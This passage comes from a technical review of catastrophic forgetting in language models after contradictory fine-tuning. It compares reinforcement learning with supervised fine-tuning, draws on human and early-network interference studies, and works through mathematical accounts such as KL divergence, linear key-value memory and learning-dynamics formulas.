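In three of the six cases, the model forgot more after training on its own initial answers than on the larger model's. Its own answers should have contained almost no confident conflicts, and training on them would normally make them even more probable, so they are unlikely to have become conflicts later. Something else must have caused much of this forgetting. Conflict may have contributed in instruction-following training, where switching to the models' own answers cut the drop by half or more.

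When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch, supervised fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come mainly from training on text that matches what the model currently writes.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning because it makes poor answers less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated this from the effect of on-policy data. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalized wrong answers but used only examples from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

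### How far the model's answers move

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training changes the model's answers to the new task. They measure this with KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before fine-tuning and $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and large if the model has become unlikely to give answers it used to favor. The researchers average it over prompts from the new task, so they can calculate it without testing any old skills.

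On-policy training tends to keep this figure small. When a model could solve a problem correctly in several ways, reinforcement learning samples solutions the model already tends to write and makes the correct ones more likely, so the model mostly keeps its preferences among them. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards whichever solution is in the training data, even if the model would almost never have written it.

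To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across the training methods, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it.

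They also chose correct labels that required the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that changing the labels can reduce forgetting without changing the training method.

The digit experiment also shows that forgetting can happen without a confident conflict. The network was originally trained on labels picked at random from the digits of the right parity, so it should have had no strong preference among the five even labels. In one run, the researchers then labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Supervised training on these arbitrary labels made the network forget more than reinforcement learning did.

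The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which would explain about 27% of the variation if the relationship is linear. When their small Qwen model trained on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions, it had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. When it learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning, it had a divergence of 34.9 and lost less than one point. Answers to different tasks vary in length, so their divergences aren't strictly comparable, but a large divergence doesn't always cause heavy forgetting.

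Diao and colleagues also tried adding a KL-divergence penalty during supervised fine-tuning. It reduced the general loss in Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 4.6 points to 1.5 but didn't help the other two models, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen learned much less mathematics with it. They tested only one penalty strength, so a different one might have worked better.

### Contradiction as a cause of large moves

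A contradictory update produces a large KL divergence because it moves probability away from an answer the model strongly favored. If training raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.001 to 0.98 and lowers the probability of every other answer in proportion, the divergence on that question is about 3.9. A consistent update that raises "Paris" from 0.98 to 0.99 gives a divergence of only 0.004.

But the figure of 3.9 is the same for a novel fact. If all the other answers shrink in proportion, the divergence depends only on the probability of "Lyon" before and after training, not on whether the rest was on "Paris" or spread over many places. Contradiction increases the divergence if training reduces "Paris" by a larger factor than the other answers. This is likely, because most of the downward pressure falls on "Paris". If "Paris" ended at 0.005, for example, the divergence would be about 5.2.

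On the updated question, a contradictory fact moves the model much further than a familiar one, but perhaps only a little further than an equally improbable novel one. The second difference seems too small to explain the wide gap in retention that Clemente and colleagues found in GPT-2-small. Contradictory training may have changed the model's answers to many questions outside the update, or moved the model further because it ran for longer. The researchers didn't measure KL divergence, so we can't tell from their results whether either happened.

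The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues with invented places also pose a difficulty for the KL account. The model learned which countries the places were in whether they had realistic names or random identifiers, so its answers about them must have moved a long way in both cases. Yet only the realistic names caused heavy forgetting. Forgetting must therefore depend both on how far the answers move and on whether the new questions resemble the old ones.

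### Teaching a correction

A method that suppresses confident conflicts will also suppress corrections. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is unsuitable for replacing outdated facts, and that it preserves a model's confident mistakes along with its knowledge. The weight on a correction isn't zero, so the model could learn it slowly, and faster once its confidence in the old answer fell. In practice, the model mostly didn't learn low-entropy conflicting tokens with entropy weighting. Their loss stayed roughly level throughout training, while standard fine-tuning drove it towards zero.

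Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, because it can reward an answer only after the model has produced it. A model that gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.001 will write it about once in a thousand attempts.

Chen and colleagues used a simple simulation in which one hump of a probability curve represented old knowledge and another had to move to a new target. When the target was fairly close, reinforcement learning moved the second hump and left the first almost unchanged. With more distant targets, it began to damage the first hump too. On-policy training may therefore protect old knowledge least when an update conflicts with it most.

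## Interference in human memory and early neural networks

By the 1940s, psychologists were studying a problem similar to contradictory updates. They taught people one answer to a cue, then a different answer to the same cue, and measured how well people remembered the first answer. People tend to forget more of what they first learned when the new material reuses the old cues than when it has different ones. In the late 1980s, researchers gave similar tasks to neural networks, which forgot far faster than people do.

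This work supports the idea that contradiction adds to forgetting. But the human experiments below mostly measured the loss of the contradicted answers themselves, which is what a developer wants when correcting a fact in a model, so they are only weak evidence about damage to unrelated knowledge.

### New answers to old cues

In paired-associate learning, people memorize a list of arbitrary word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", until they can give the second word when they see the first. Psychologists call this list A-B, where A stands for the cues and B for the answers. They then teach a new list of one of these kinds:

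| New list | Example | Relation to the old list | Closest kind of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C | locomotive–banana | Same cues, new answers | Contradictory |
| C-D | teapot–gravel | New cues, new answers | Novel |

The letters show only whether a list shares words with A-B, so C stands for answers in one design and cues in the other.

Psychologists call it retroactive interference when learning a new list makes people worse at recalling the old one. The C-D list is a useful control because it involves as much new learning as the A-C list but gives no cue a second answer. Extra forgetting after A-C should therefore come from the shared cues. Most experiments on language models lack such a closely matched control.

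In a 1959 A-C experiment, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. Recall of the old adjectives declined gradually (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). When people stopped improving on the new list, they could still recall more than half of the old one. Barnes and Underwood let people give both adjectives for each syllable, so competition from the new adjective is unlikely to explain all of the loss.

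In 1949, Charles Osgood published a general account of how learning a new list affects recall of an old one, based on the similarity of their cues and answers. When the cues are identical, learning the same answers again helps recall. Interference grows as the new answers become less like the old ones, and Osgood expected it to be worst when they were opposites. Both the benefit and the harm shrink as the cues become less alike, and with unrelated cues the new list should make almost no difference.

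Later experiments largely support Osgood's claim about answers. According to *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes*, interference in A-C learning generally falls from substantial to almost none when the old and new answers are related in meaning. Barnes and Underwood even found that people who learned near-synonyms of the old answers, such as "scared" after "afraid", became better at recalling the old list, as *Interpolated retrieval retroactively increases recall and promotes cross-episode memory interdependence* notes.

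Cross-entropy loss does not depend on meaning in this way, so some of the confident conflicts that Diao and colleagues found, such as "truncated icosahedron" in place of "ball", would hardly count as interference in Osgood's sense.

Osgood's account also gives no reason to expect damage to unrelated knowledge. If it applied to language models, training a model to answer that the capital of France is Lyon would interfere most with the old answer, Paris, perhaps a little with its knowledge of Belgium's capital, and hardly at all with its knowledge of the chemical symbol for tungsten.

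### A-B, A-C learning in a network

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen gave the A-B, A-C task to a small neural network. One group of input units represented the cue, and another represented the context, an arbitrary pattern indicating which list to use. Both groups fed a layer of hidden units, which fed the output units for the answer. They trained the network on A-B, then on A-C alone, and tested A-B along the way.

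*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes a neural network that lost virtually all of the first list it had learned before it got any of the second list right. People in Barnes and Underwood's experiment could still recall most of the first list after learning the second.

The network's failure is more surprising because the context units made "locomotive" in the old list a different input from "locomotive" in the new list, so a network could in principle give both answers without contradiction. A sentence stating that Lyon is the capital of France usually has no such marker to separate it from the old fact.

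McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on arithmetic. It learned 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials on the new ones, to 1% after another five, and to zero by 15 trials.

Adding two doesn't contradict adding one, so the network forgot everything after what looks like a consistent update. But it may still have predicted wrong answers to the new problems, since a network trained only to add one could well answer 5 to "4 + 2". Zucchet and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence about invented people. Either way, these two experiments show how severe forgetting can be, but not that contradiction makes it worse, because neither includes a C-D list.

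French attributes catastrophic forgetting largely to overlap between a network's internal representations. If two inputs activate many of the same hidden units, a change that corrects the network's answer to one will also alter its answer to the other. Researchers reduced forgetting by making each input activate fewer units, but the networks then generalized less well to new examples.

Earlier training can also reduce interference. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who trained networks on random samples from a highly regular domain before teaching them anything new. Catastrophic interference then disappeared, probably because the new examples were so much like the old ones that the networks hardly had to change. A language model has had an enormous amount of earlier training, which may be one reason consistent updates often do little damage.

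Osgood's account suggests how this could be consistent with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, whose model forgot more when new place names resembled real ones. Similar cues help when they call for similar answers and do harm when they call for different ones. McRae and Hetherington's new examples followed the pattern of the old ones, whereas a model cannot infer from the name "Bergadena" that the place is in Greece.

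### The penguin

McClelland and colleagues studied what happens when new information conflicts with an organized body of knowledge. They used a network designed by David Rumelhart. It had one input unit for each of eight living things, such as "robin" and "oak", and one for each of four relations, such as "is a" and "can". Given "robin can", it learned to turn on the output units for "grow", "move" and "fly". During training, it developed similar patterns of activity for similar things, and the patterns for the two birds among the eight were nearly the same.

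The researchers then trained the network on facts about the penguin, a bird that swims but does not fly. Focused training repeated only these facts, while interleaved training mixed them with everything the network had learned before. Both used the same learning rate.

Focused training taught the penguin facts much faster, but the network began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim, while its answers about birds became much worse. With interleaved training, the network learned about penguins slowly and showed only a hint of interference, because training on robins and canaries repeatedly corrected the shift towards treating birds as swimmers that the penguin facts caused.

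McClelland and colleagues used this result to explain why the brain might need two learning systems. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later reactivates them, often during sleep. The neocortex, which holds general knowledge, changes a little with each reactivation and so learns new material interleaved with old. This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus can lose recent memories but keep much older ones.

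The new fact about penguins conflicts with a general rule about birds, much like the case of O'Neill and colleagues' invented metal. It is not a straightforward contradictory update, because the network had no earlier answer about penguins. Still, the simulation is more relevant to language models than studies of recall for a contradicted list, because it measured damage to facts about other animals and plants.

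### Why consistent facts fit in easily

Experiments on rats challenged the idea that the neocortex has to learn slowly. Tse and colleagues (2007) gave rats a piece of flavored food, then let them search an arena for more of that flavor. Each flavor had its own fixed place. The rats needed many daily sessions to learn six pairs of flavors and places. The researchers then replaced two of these pairs with new flavors in new places, and the rats learned both new pairs in one session.

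Two days after that session, the researchers damaged the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered the old and new pairs, though they could not learn any further pairs. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats showed no improvement after one session with two new pairs. Existing knowledge of the arena seemed to let the neocortex learn new facts quickly.

In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, McClelland (2013) returned to Rumelhart's network to look for an explanation. He compared the penguin with a trout that swims like other fish and a cardinal that flies like other birds. With the same settings and focused training, the network learned about the trout and the cardinal quickly and with little interference. Learning about the penguin took many more presentations and caused considerable damage.

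The difference came from which connections had to change. Each new animal had its own input unit, connected to a layer that represented what kind of thing the animal was. To learn about the trout, the network mainly had to adjust those connections until its representation of the trout resembled the salmon's. No other animal used those connections, so changing them could not affect any old fact.

Training on "penguin is a bird" pulls the network's representation of the penguin towards the birds, while training on "penguin can swim" pulls it towards the fish. These changes partly cancel out, leaving errors that training can correct only by changing later connections, which all the animals and plants share.

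McClelland measured this cancellation in a related simulation by comparing how far the weights into the representation layer moved overall with the total of their movements at every step:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |\text{net change in } w_{ij}|}{\sum_{\text{steps}} \sum_{i,j} |\text{change in } w_{ij} \text{ at that step}|}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is a single connection weight. A weight that rises by 3 and then falls by 2 has moved 5 in total for a net change of 1, so its efficiency is 0.2. Efficiency was 0.93 for consistent animals and 0.27 for invented items that combined features in impossible ways, such as a plant that is also a fish and can sing.

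He also froze every connection except those from the new item's input unit. After 20 passes through the training examples, every output for the trout was closer to the right value than the wrong one. The penguin's outputs had not all reached that point after 100 passes.

Language models build a name such as "Bergadena" from tokens that also appear in other names, rather than giving each subject its own input unit. The weights that process those tokens also serve many other inputs, so learning even a consistent fact can interfere with other facts. But if the model can learn the fact by linking the subject to patterns it already uses, the weights that hold other facts may need to change less.

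A new fact can also be only partly consistent with existing knowledge. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) found in *Integration of new information in memory* that their networks could quickly learn the part of a new item that fit known dimensions, meaning patterns of features that already vary together, such as those that separate birds from fish. Anything that needed a new dimension required gradual, interleaved training. If the new item overlapped with only one branch of the network's knowledge, the interleaving could concentrate on that branch. For an unusual bird, this might mean reviewing other birds but not trees.

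The finding that inconsistent facts do more damage comes from the network simulations. The rat experiments are less direct evidence about contradiction because the rats in these comparisons did not have to learn a new place for an old flavor. The new pairs had new flavors and new places, so they were closer to a C-D list than an A-C list, and the rats learned slowly in an unfamiliar arena. Tse and colleagues therefore showed that relevant knowledge speeds up learning.

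### Do people resist contradiction?

Clemente and colleagues argue that people, unlike language models, naturally resist contradictory information and can remember that Pluto used to count as a planet. The 2024 review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* also describes humans as excellent continual learners and says deep neural networks almost completely lack this ability.

Paired-associate experiments support part of this contrast. People keep much more of the old list than McCloskey and Cohen's network did, but they learn the new list without resisting it and forget a substantial part of the old one as a result. People have no reason to defend an arbitrary pair like "dax–regal", and they may be more stubborn about facts they understand and care about. To show this, researchers would need to contradict such facts and measure both how readily people accept the change and what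 happens to their other knowledge.

People in these experiments also know that they are learning two lists. In a model of human memory that Raaijmakers helped to develop, retrieval depends partly on how well the context during the test matches the context stored with the memory. Someone who remembers Pluto's old status can likewise link it to a time before the definition changed. Much of the advantage that Clemente and colleagues see in people could come from storing such context, which a bare sentence like "The capital of France is Lyon" doesn't provide. Wu and colleagues found that language models can sometimes keep both answers too.

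Brains can also show something like catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, Brashers-Krug and colleagues found it in people who learned one movement task after another, though people seemed immune under other conditions. The researchers suggest that motor memories become more stable through consolidation. McClelland and colleagues cite work by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich in which highly repetitive movements made neurons in the sensory cortex respond less distinctly and led to a loss of coordination. Practicing a mixture of exercises could reverse this.

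French describes a case in rats that resembles A-C learning. The rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8, so the original training seemed to have left no trace. Other rats learned both durations together before learning them one at a time, and they could switch back quickly.

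## Mathematical accounts of the asymmetry

Simple theory predicts that, all else being equal, one contradictory fact should disturb a model's other knowledge about 1.4 times as much as one novel fact. This difference is far too small to explain why GPT-2-small kept 18% of its old facts after fine-tuning on contradictory facts and 93% after fine-tuning on new ones. In the design that Clemente and colleagues used, the simplest linear model predicts no difference.

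The worked figures below are illustrative. They come from invented probabilities and idealized networks, not from measurements of language models.

### The gradient at the output

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of France and "Lyon" 0.001, with the other 0.049 spread evenly over 49 tokens. For the birthplace of Orla Vintresk, an invented person, it gives 20 places, including Lyon and Paris, a probability of 0.05 each. In both cases, the training target is "Lyon".

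The gradient at the output is again $p - 1$ for "Lyon" and $p$ for every other token, so its length is

$$|g| = \sqrt{(1-p_{\text{new}})^2 + \sum_{i \neq \text{new}} p_i^2}$$

For the contradiction, this gives

$$\sqrt{0.999^2 + 0.95^2 + 49 \times 0.001^2} \approx 1.38$$

and for the novel fact

$$\sqrt{0.95^2 + 19 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.97$$

The first training step is therefore only about 1.4 times larger for the contradiction, and other starting probabilities can't widen the gap much. For a given probability of the new answer, the gradient is longest when a single rival holds all the remaining probability. It is then $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as long as when that probability is spread over very many rivals.

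Diao and colleagues attribute the damage from confident conflicts to a "very large gradient" and say that updates are gentler when the model is uncertain. At the output, the gradient is smaller for an uncertain model mainly because such a model often gives the training token a fair amount of probability. When the token is equally improbable in both cases, confidence in a different token makes the output gradient at most 41% larger. The gradient for the weights also depends on the layers below the output, so the difference there could be larger or smaller.

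The contradictory update also requires a larger change in the log-odds of "Lyon" against its strongest rival, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "Lyon" and "Paris" swap probabilities, so that "Lyon" ends at 0.95 and "Paris" at 0.001, the log-odds rise from −6.9 to 6.9, a change of about 13.7. In the novel case, "Lyon" starts level with its rivals and ends at 0.95 while the other 19 places share 0.05, a change of about 5.9.

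A longer distance doesn't always require more steps, though. If training could adjust the scores directly, in small steps proportional to the gradient, it would need about the same number of steps to bring "Lyon" to 0.95 in both cases. The contradiction's gradient is larger at first, and both updates take most of their steps near the end, where the gradient is small. When "Lyon" reached 0.95, "Paris" would still have a probability of about 0.01, so the distance would be nearer 11 than 13.7. An optimizer with equal-sized steps would need about 1.4 times as many for the contradiction. GPT-2-small needed twice as many epochs, so the output scores probably don't account for all of the extra difficulty.

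### A linear memory

To see how an update affects other facts, we need a model of where the network stores them. The simplest is a matrix $W$ that turns a key, a vector standing for the question, into a value, a vector standing for the answer. If the key $k$ has length 1, this change makes the matrix return the value $v$ for it:

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)k^\top$$

Gradient descent on this one pair would end at the same matrix if it minimized the squared error. For the key $q$ of some other question, the output changes by

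$$W'q - Wq = (v - Wk)(k \cdot q)$$

The first factor is the error, the difference between the new value and what the memory returned before. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which is their cosine similarity if $q$ also has length 1. ROME's formula has the same structure, with a correction for how keys vary over ordinary text.

Suppose the answers' value vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. When an update replaces one answer with another, the error has length $\sqrt{2}$. For a new fact, the memory returns a vector near zero before the update, so the error has length about 1.

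| Update | Error | Overlap with the other question | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.41 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Novel fact, ordinary name | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Novel fact, unusual name | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Contradiction increases the disturbance by 41%, while replacing the unusual name with the ordinary one increases it fivefold. Overlap can therefore have a much greater effect than the size of the error. This fits the results of Kaplan and colleagues, whose models forgot far more after learning about places with realistic names than about places with random identifiers.

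Overlapping keys also blur the distinction between novel and contradictory facts. If a new key resembles many stored keys, the memory returns a mixture of their values instead of nothing. In this linear setting, the mixture corresponds to a wrong guess about an unfamiliar person, and the new fact has to overwrite it.

The comparison with a language model has some support from work by Geva and colleagues, which Clemente and colleagues cite, showing that a transformer's feed-forward layers act as stores of keys and values. But the linear memory doesn't account for changes in the keys. In a transformer, earlier layers compute the keys, and full fine-tuning changes those layers too. An old fact can then become unreachable because its key has moved, even if its stored value is intact.

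### Which other answers change

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a more general formula for how one training step changes a network's predictions elsewhere. If the network takes a small step on question $x_u$ with answer $y_u$, its log-probabilities for another question $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

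Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the same output gradient as before. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a weight change made for one question alters the scores for the other. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities and depends only on the network's current prediction for $x_o$.

The researchers illustrated this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for similar-looking pictures of other digits, but barely changed it for dissimilar ones. Since 4s and 9s look alike, the trained network gave "9" some extra probability when it saw a 4.

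If only the last layer of a network changes, $K$ is the overlap between the inputs to that layer and is the same for every token. In the Lyon example, we can then calculate how the scores for another question change, assuming an overlap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1.

| Score on the other question | After the contradiction | After the novel fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | +0.100 | +0.095 |
| "Paris" | −0.095 | −0.005 |

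If the other question asks which city the Louvre is in, the contradiction lowers the score of the right answer, "Paris", 19 times as much. If it asks for the chemical symbol for tungsten, "Paris" was already an implausible answer, so lowering its score makes almost no difference. The score for "Lyon" rises by nearly the same amount in both cases. In this simple version, contradiction does its extra damage to facts that share the answer the update displaces.

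Shared answers may have contributed to the losses in GPT-2-small, since many CounterFact answers recur. But the effects would partly cancel, because some contradictions introduce an answer that others remove. Shared answers also can't explain the heavy losses that Zhang and colleagues measured on facts that shared no entity with the updates.

In a transformer whose layers all change, $K$ is a full matrix, and lowering the score of "Paris" can alter the scores of other tokens. The formula still applies to each small step. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They tested this assumption on digit recognition and language models, but it seems least likely to hold in a run that destroys most of a model's earlier knowledge.

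Text adds another difficulty because each token's prediction depends on the tokens before it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer work that includes Ren and Sutherland's analysis, says that extending the framework to language-model fine-tuning is not straightforward. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids the problem by applying the formula only to the first token of each answer, a simplification that loses little for facts with one-word answers.

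### Similar inputs with different outputs

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analyzed forgetting between whole tasks instead of single facts. In this model, a hidden vector $s$ generates both the input, $x = As$, and the correct output, $y = Bs$. A linear network learns one task, then a second one with different matrices. The correlation between the two versions of $A$, written $\rho_a$, measures how similar the inputs are. The correlation between the two versions of $B$, written $\rho_b$, measures how similar the required outputs are. After the network has learned the second task, its average score for retaining the first is

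$$R = 1 - \rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

This score is based on squared error and isn't a share of facts. A score of 1 means that the network has lost nothing, 0 means that it does no better on the first task than an untrained network, and a negative score means that it does worse. The formula gives these values:

| Input similarity $\rho_a$ | Unrelated outputs ($\rho_b = 0$) | Partly similar outputs ($\rho_b = 0.5$) | Same outputs ($\rho_b = 1$) |
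|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Training a model to give unrelated outputs for familiar inputs does the most harm, and a contradictory update does exactly this. The penguin in the simulation by McClelland and colleagues is a milder case, with many features of a bird but some of the outputs of a fish. Learning familiar outputs for unfamiliar inputs does almost no harm.

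The −1 has the same origin as the $\sqrt{2}$ in the linear memory. An untrained network outputs zero and has a squared error of 1. A network that has learned an unrelated output for the same input has a squared error of 2, so it starts a contradictory task with twice the error of an untrained network.

But the −1 applies to the task whose outputs the new training replaced. Unrelated facts correspond to the top row of the table, where inputs share little and the network keeps 0.99 whatever outputs the new task requires. Hiratani's result explains well why a contradiction overwrites the fact it contradicts. It predicts broad damage only if the network represents most factual questions in very similar ways. In that case, novel facts should also do a lot of harm, because their answers are usually unrelated to the old ones.

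In Hiratani's model, restricting the share of weights that could change had no effect on retention, provided that the input had many more dimensions than the hidden vector. Similarly, Clemente and colleagues could not protect old facts from 1,000 contradictions by choosing different neurons to update. Switching off a different random half of the inputs for each task helped in Hiratani's model, because it halved the effective input similarity. With identical inputs and unrelated outputs, it would raise the retention score from −1 to 0.69. This method only works if the network is given the identity of the current task.

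Hiratani's formula assumes a linear network with unlimited training data and covers only tasks with correlations of zero or more, which excludes tasks that reverse an earlier rule. A nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained to map pictures of digits to short numerical codes, showed the same broad pattern. Its score fell below zero when the second task kept the pictures and changed the codes, but stayed high when the second task shuffled the pixels and kept the codes. Hiratani notes that networks with hidden layers should be able to adapt their features and outputs separately, so the size of the effect in a transformer is unknown.

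In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied networks that learn their own features, training a two-layer "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. For students with few hidden units and very large inputs, they derived equations that predict the error throughout training, assuming that the student never sees the same example twice. The equations predict the most forgetting when the teachers' features are moderately similar. The student can use different hidden units for each teacher if their features are unrelated. If the features are identical, it forgets quickly at first but then recovers, since the same units serve both teachers.

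Lee and colleagues then varied feature similarity and output similarity independently in simulations of much wider networks. Lasting forgetting was worst when both similarities were moderate. For a given total similarity, it was milder when one was high and the other low. This seems to conflict with Hiratani's finding that identical inputs with unrelated outputs are the worst case.

The likely reason is that Lee and colleagues gave the student a separate output layer for each task. The student could keep a different answer in each layer, so the tasks never contradicted each other, and all the forgetting came from changes to the features the tasks shared. Hiratani's network is closer to a language model in this respect, because a language model has a single output layer for all its facts. The results of Lee and colleagues are more useful for understanding collateral damage in the inner layers,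 and they give no reason to expect contradiction to make that damage worse.

### From a factor of 1.4 to 18% retention

The contradictions in the experiment by Clemente and colleagues had the same subjects and relations as the new facts from the stage before. In the linear memory, this means that both stages wrote to the same keys. If the model first learns the value $v_1$ for a key and then replaces it with $v_2$, the total change to another question's output is

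$$(v_1 - Wk)(k \cdot q) + (v_2 - v_1)(k \cdot q) = (v_2 - Wk)(k \cdot q)$$

The first answer cancels out, so the old facts end up with the same disturbance as if the model had learned the contradictory answer straight away, as a novel fact. The same is true for 1,000 facts with overlapping keys if training continues until the memory returns every new value exactly. The linear memory therefore predicts about 93% retention after both kinds of update, assuming the false answers are otherwise like the true ones.

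Real networks may not cancel the first disturbance so neatly, because the keys can move between the two stages. To estimate roughly how much difference this could make, suppose the disturbances to old facts follow a normal distribution, and the model loses a fact when its disturbance passes a fixed limit in either direction. If the model keeps 93% of old facts after learning only the new ones, the limit must be about 1.8 standard deviations.

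| Assumption | Size of disturbance | Old facts retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New facts only | 1 | 93 (measured) |
| Contradictions added, with exact cancellation | 1 | 93 |
| Contradictions added, with no cancellation | 1.7 | 70 |
| As above, with the contradictions' effect doubled | 3 | 45 |
| Size needed to match the experiment | 8 | 18 (measured) |

The allowance for the doubled epochs in the fourth row is generous, because further training has no effect in a linear memory once the new answer is in place. Even with that allowance, the model keeps more than twice as many old facts as GPT-2-small did. The extra steps would explain the result only if each one did much more damage than the linear theory implies.

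Another possibility is that many updates push the model in a shared direction. The sum of 1,000 equal disturbances is only about 32 times as long as one of them if they point in random directions, but 1,000 times as long if they all point the same way. Even a small common component can therefore make a large difference. Allowing for the factor of 1.4, contradictions would disturb old facts eight times as much as novel facts do if each contradiction's disturbance had about 18% of its length along one shared direction and the disturbances from novel facts had no common direction.

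The linear memory model does not predict that updates for contradictions have more in common than updates for novel facts. The error for a contradiction is the new value minus the old one, so any component that all answers share cancels out. In a real network, updates for contradictions could still share a direction if the network learned to suppress recently memorized answers in general.

Accumulation in a shared direction should also do more damage as the number of facts grows, so it poorly explains the collapse after only ten contradictions under full fine-tuning. With ten updates, perfect alignment can increase the total disturbance by at most a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so overtraining remains the likelier cause.

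### A general change in the model's answers

The remaining possibility is that training changes how the model responds to many questions, including those whose stored facts are still intact. Ren and Sutherland observed a change of this kind in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 conversational prompts, each paired with one preferred response. After every 25 updates, they measured how likely the model was to give various other responses to 500 of those prompts.

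Rewordings of the correct response, which the model never trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. So did unrelated English sentences. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Learning one response also raises the probability of similar ones, but probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of the training response takes probability from others. As the model learns the response, the gradient shrinks and the first effect weakens. Strings of random words, which had little in common with the training response, became less likely throughout.

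The correct responses to other training prompts, by contrast, kept becoming more likely as replies to the wrong prompt, because the model was also training on them directly. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with material from another. O'Neill and colleagues saw the same kind of error when their model answered questions about earlier facts with material from later ones.

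This effect could extend well beyond connected facts. A model that has just learned 1,000 short statements may become more likely to give one of their answers to almost any question in a similar format. But novel statements should also affect other answers this way, and Ren and Sutherland didn't compare them with contradictory ones. They also measured the probability of conversational responses, not whether the models still answered factual questions correctly.

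Ren and Sutherland's analysis suggests that training directly against an old answer can be harmful. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), raise the probability of a preferred response and lower that of a rejected one. If the rejected response is already improbable, lowering its probability further tends to make nearly every other response less likely too and to concentrate probability on the one that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and prove it for a simple classifier. In their DPO experiments, all the responses they tracked became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

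In ordinary fine-tuning on "Lyon", by contrast, the downward pressure on "Paris" equals its current probability, so the pressure fades as "Paris" becomes less likely. Squeezing is therefore an unlikely cause of the losses in GPT-2-small, but a developer who explicitly penalized "Paris" could trigger squeezing by continuing the penalty after the model had stopped giving that answer.

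## Whether damaged knowledge is erased or only hidden

A model that gives wrong answers after fine-tuning may still hold much of the knowledge it seems to have lost. In one experiment, training on new facts cut accuracy on old ones from nearly 100% to about 10%. Brief retraining on half of the old facts then brought accuracy on the other half back to almost 100%.

The new facts in that experiment did not contradict what the model already knew. None of the studies below ran the same test on unrelated facts after a contradictory update, so it's unclear how much of the heavy loss in GPT-2-small was erasure. Contradictory training may also teach a model to give false answers in general, and there is good evidence that this can happen while much of the true information remains.

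### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model no longer gives W as the symbol for tungsten after an update about something else. Training may have erased the fact, so that nothing in the weights favors W. It may have suppressed recall, so that the weights still link tungsten to W but another change makes a different answer more likely. Or the model may now respond to questions differently, for example by repeating recent training text or giving false answers in general.

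| Test | Fact erased | Recall suppressed | New way of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain briefly on other old facts | Little recovery | Recovery | Recovery |
| Change the form of the question | Little recovery | Perhaps some recovery | Recovery, if the new form doesn't trigger the new behavior |
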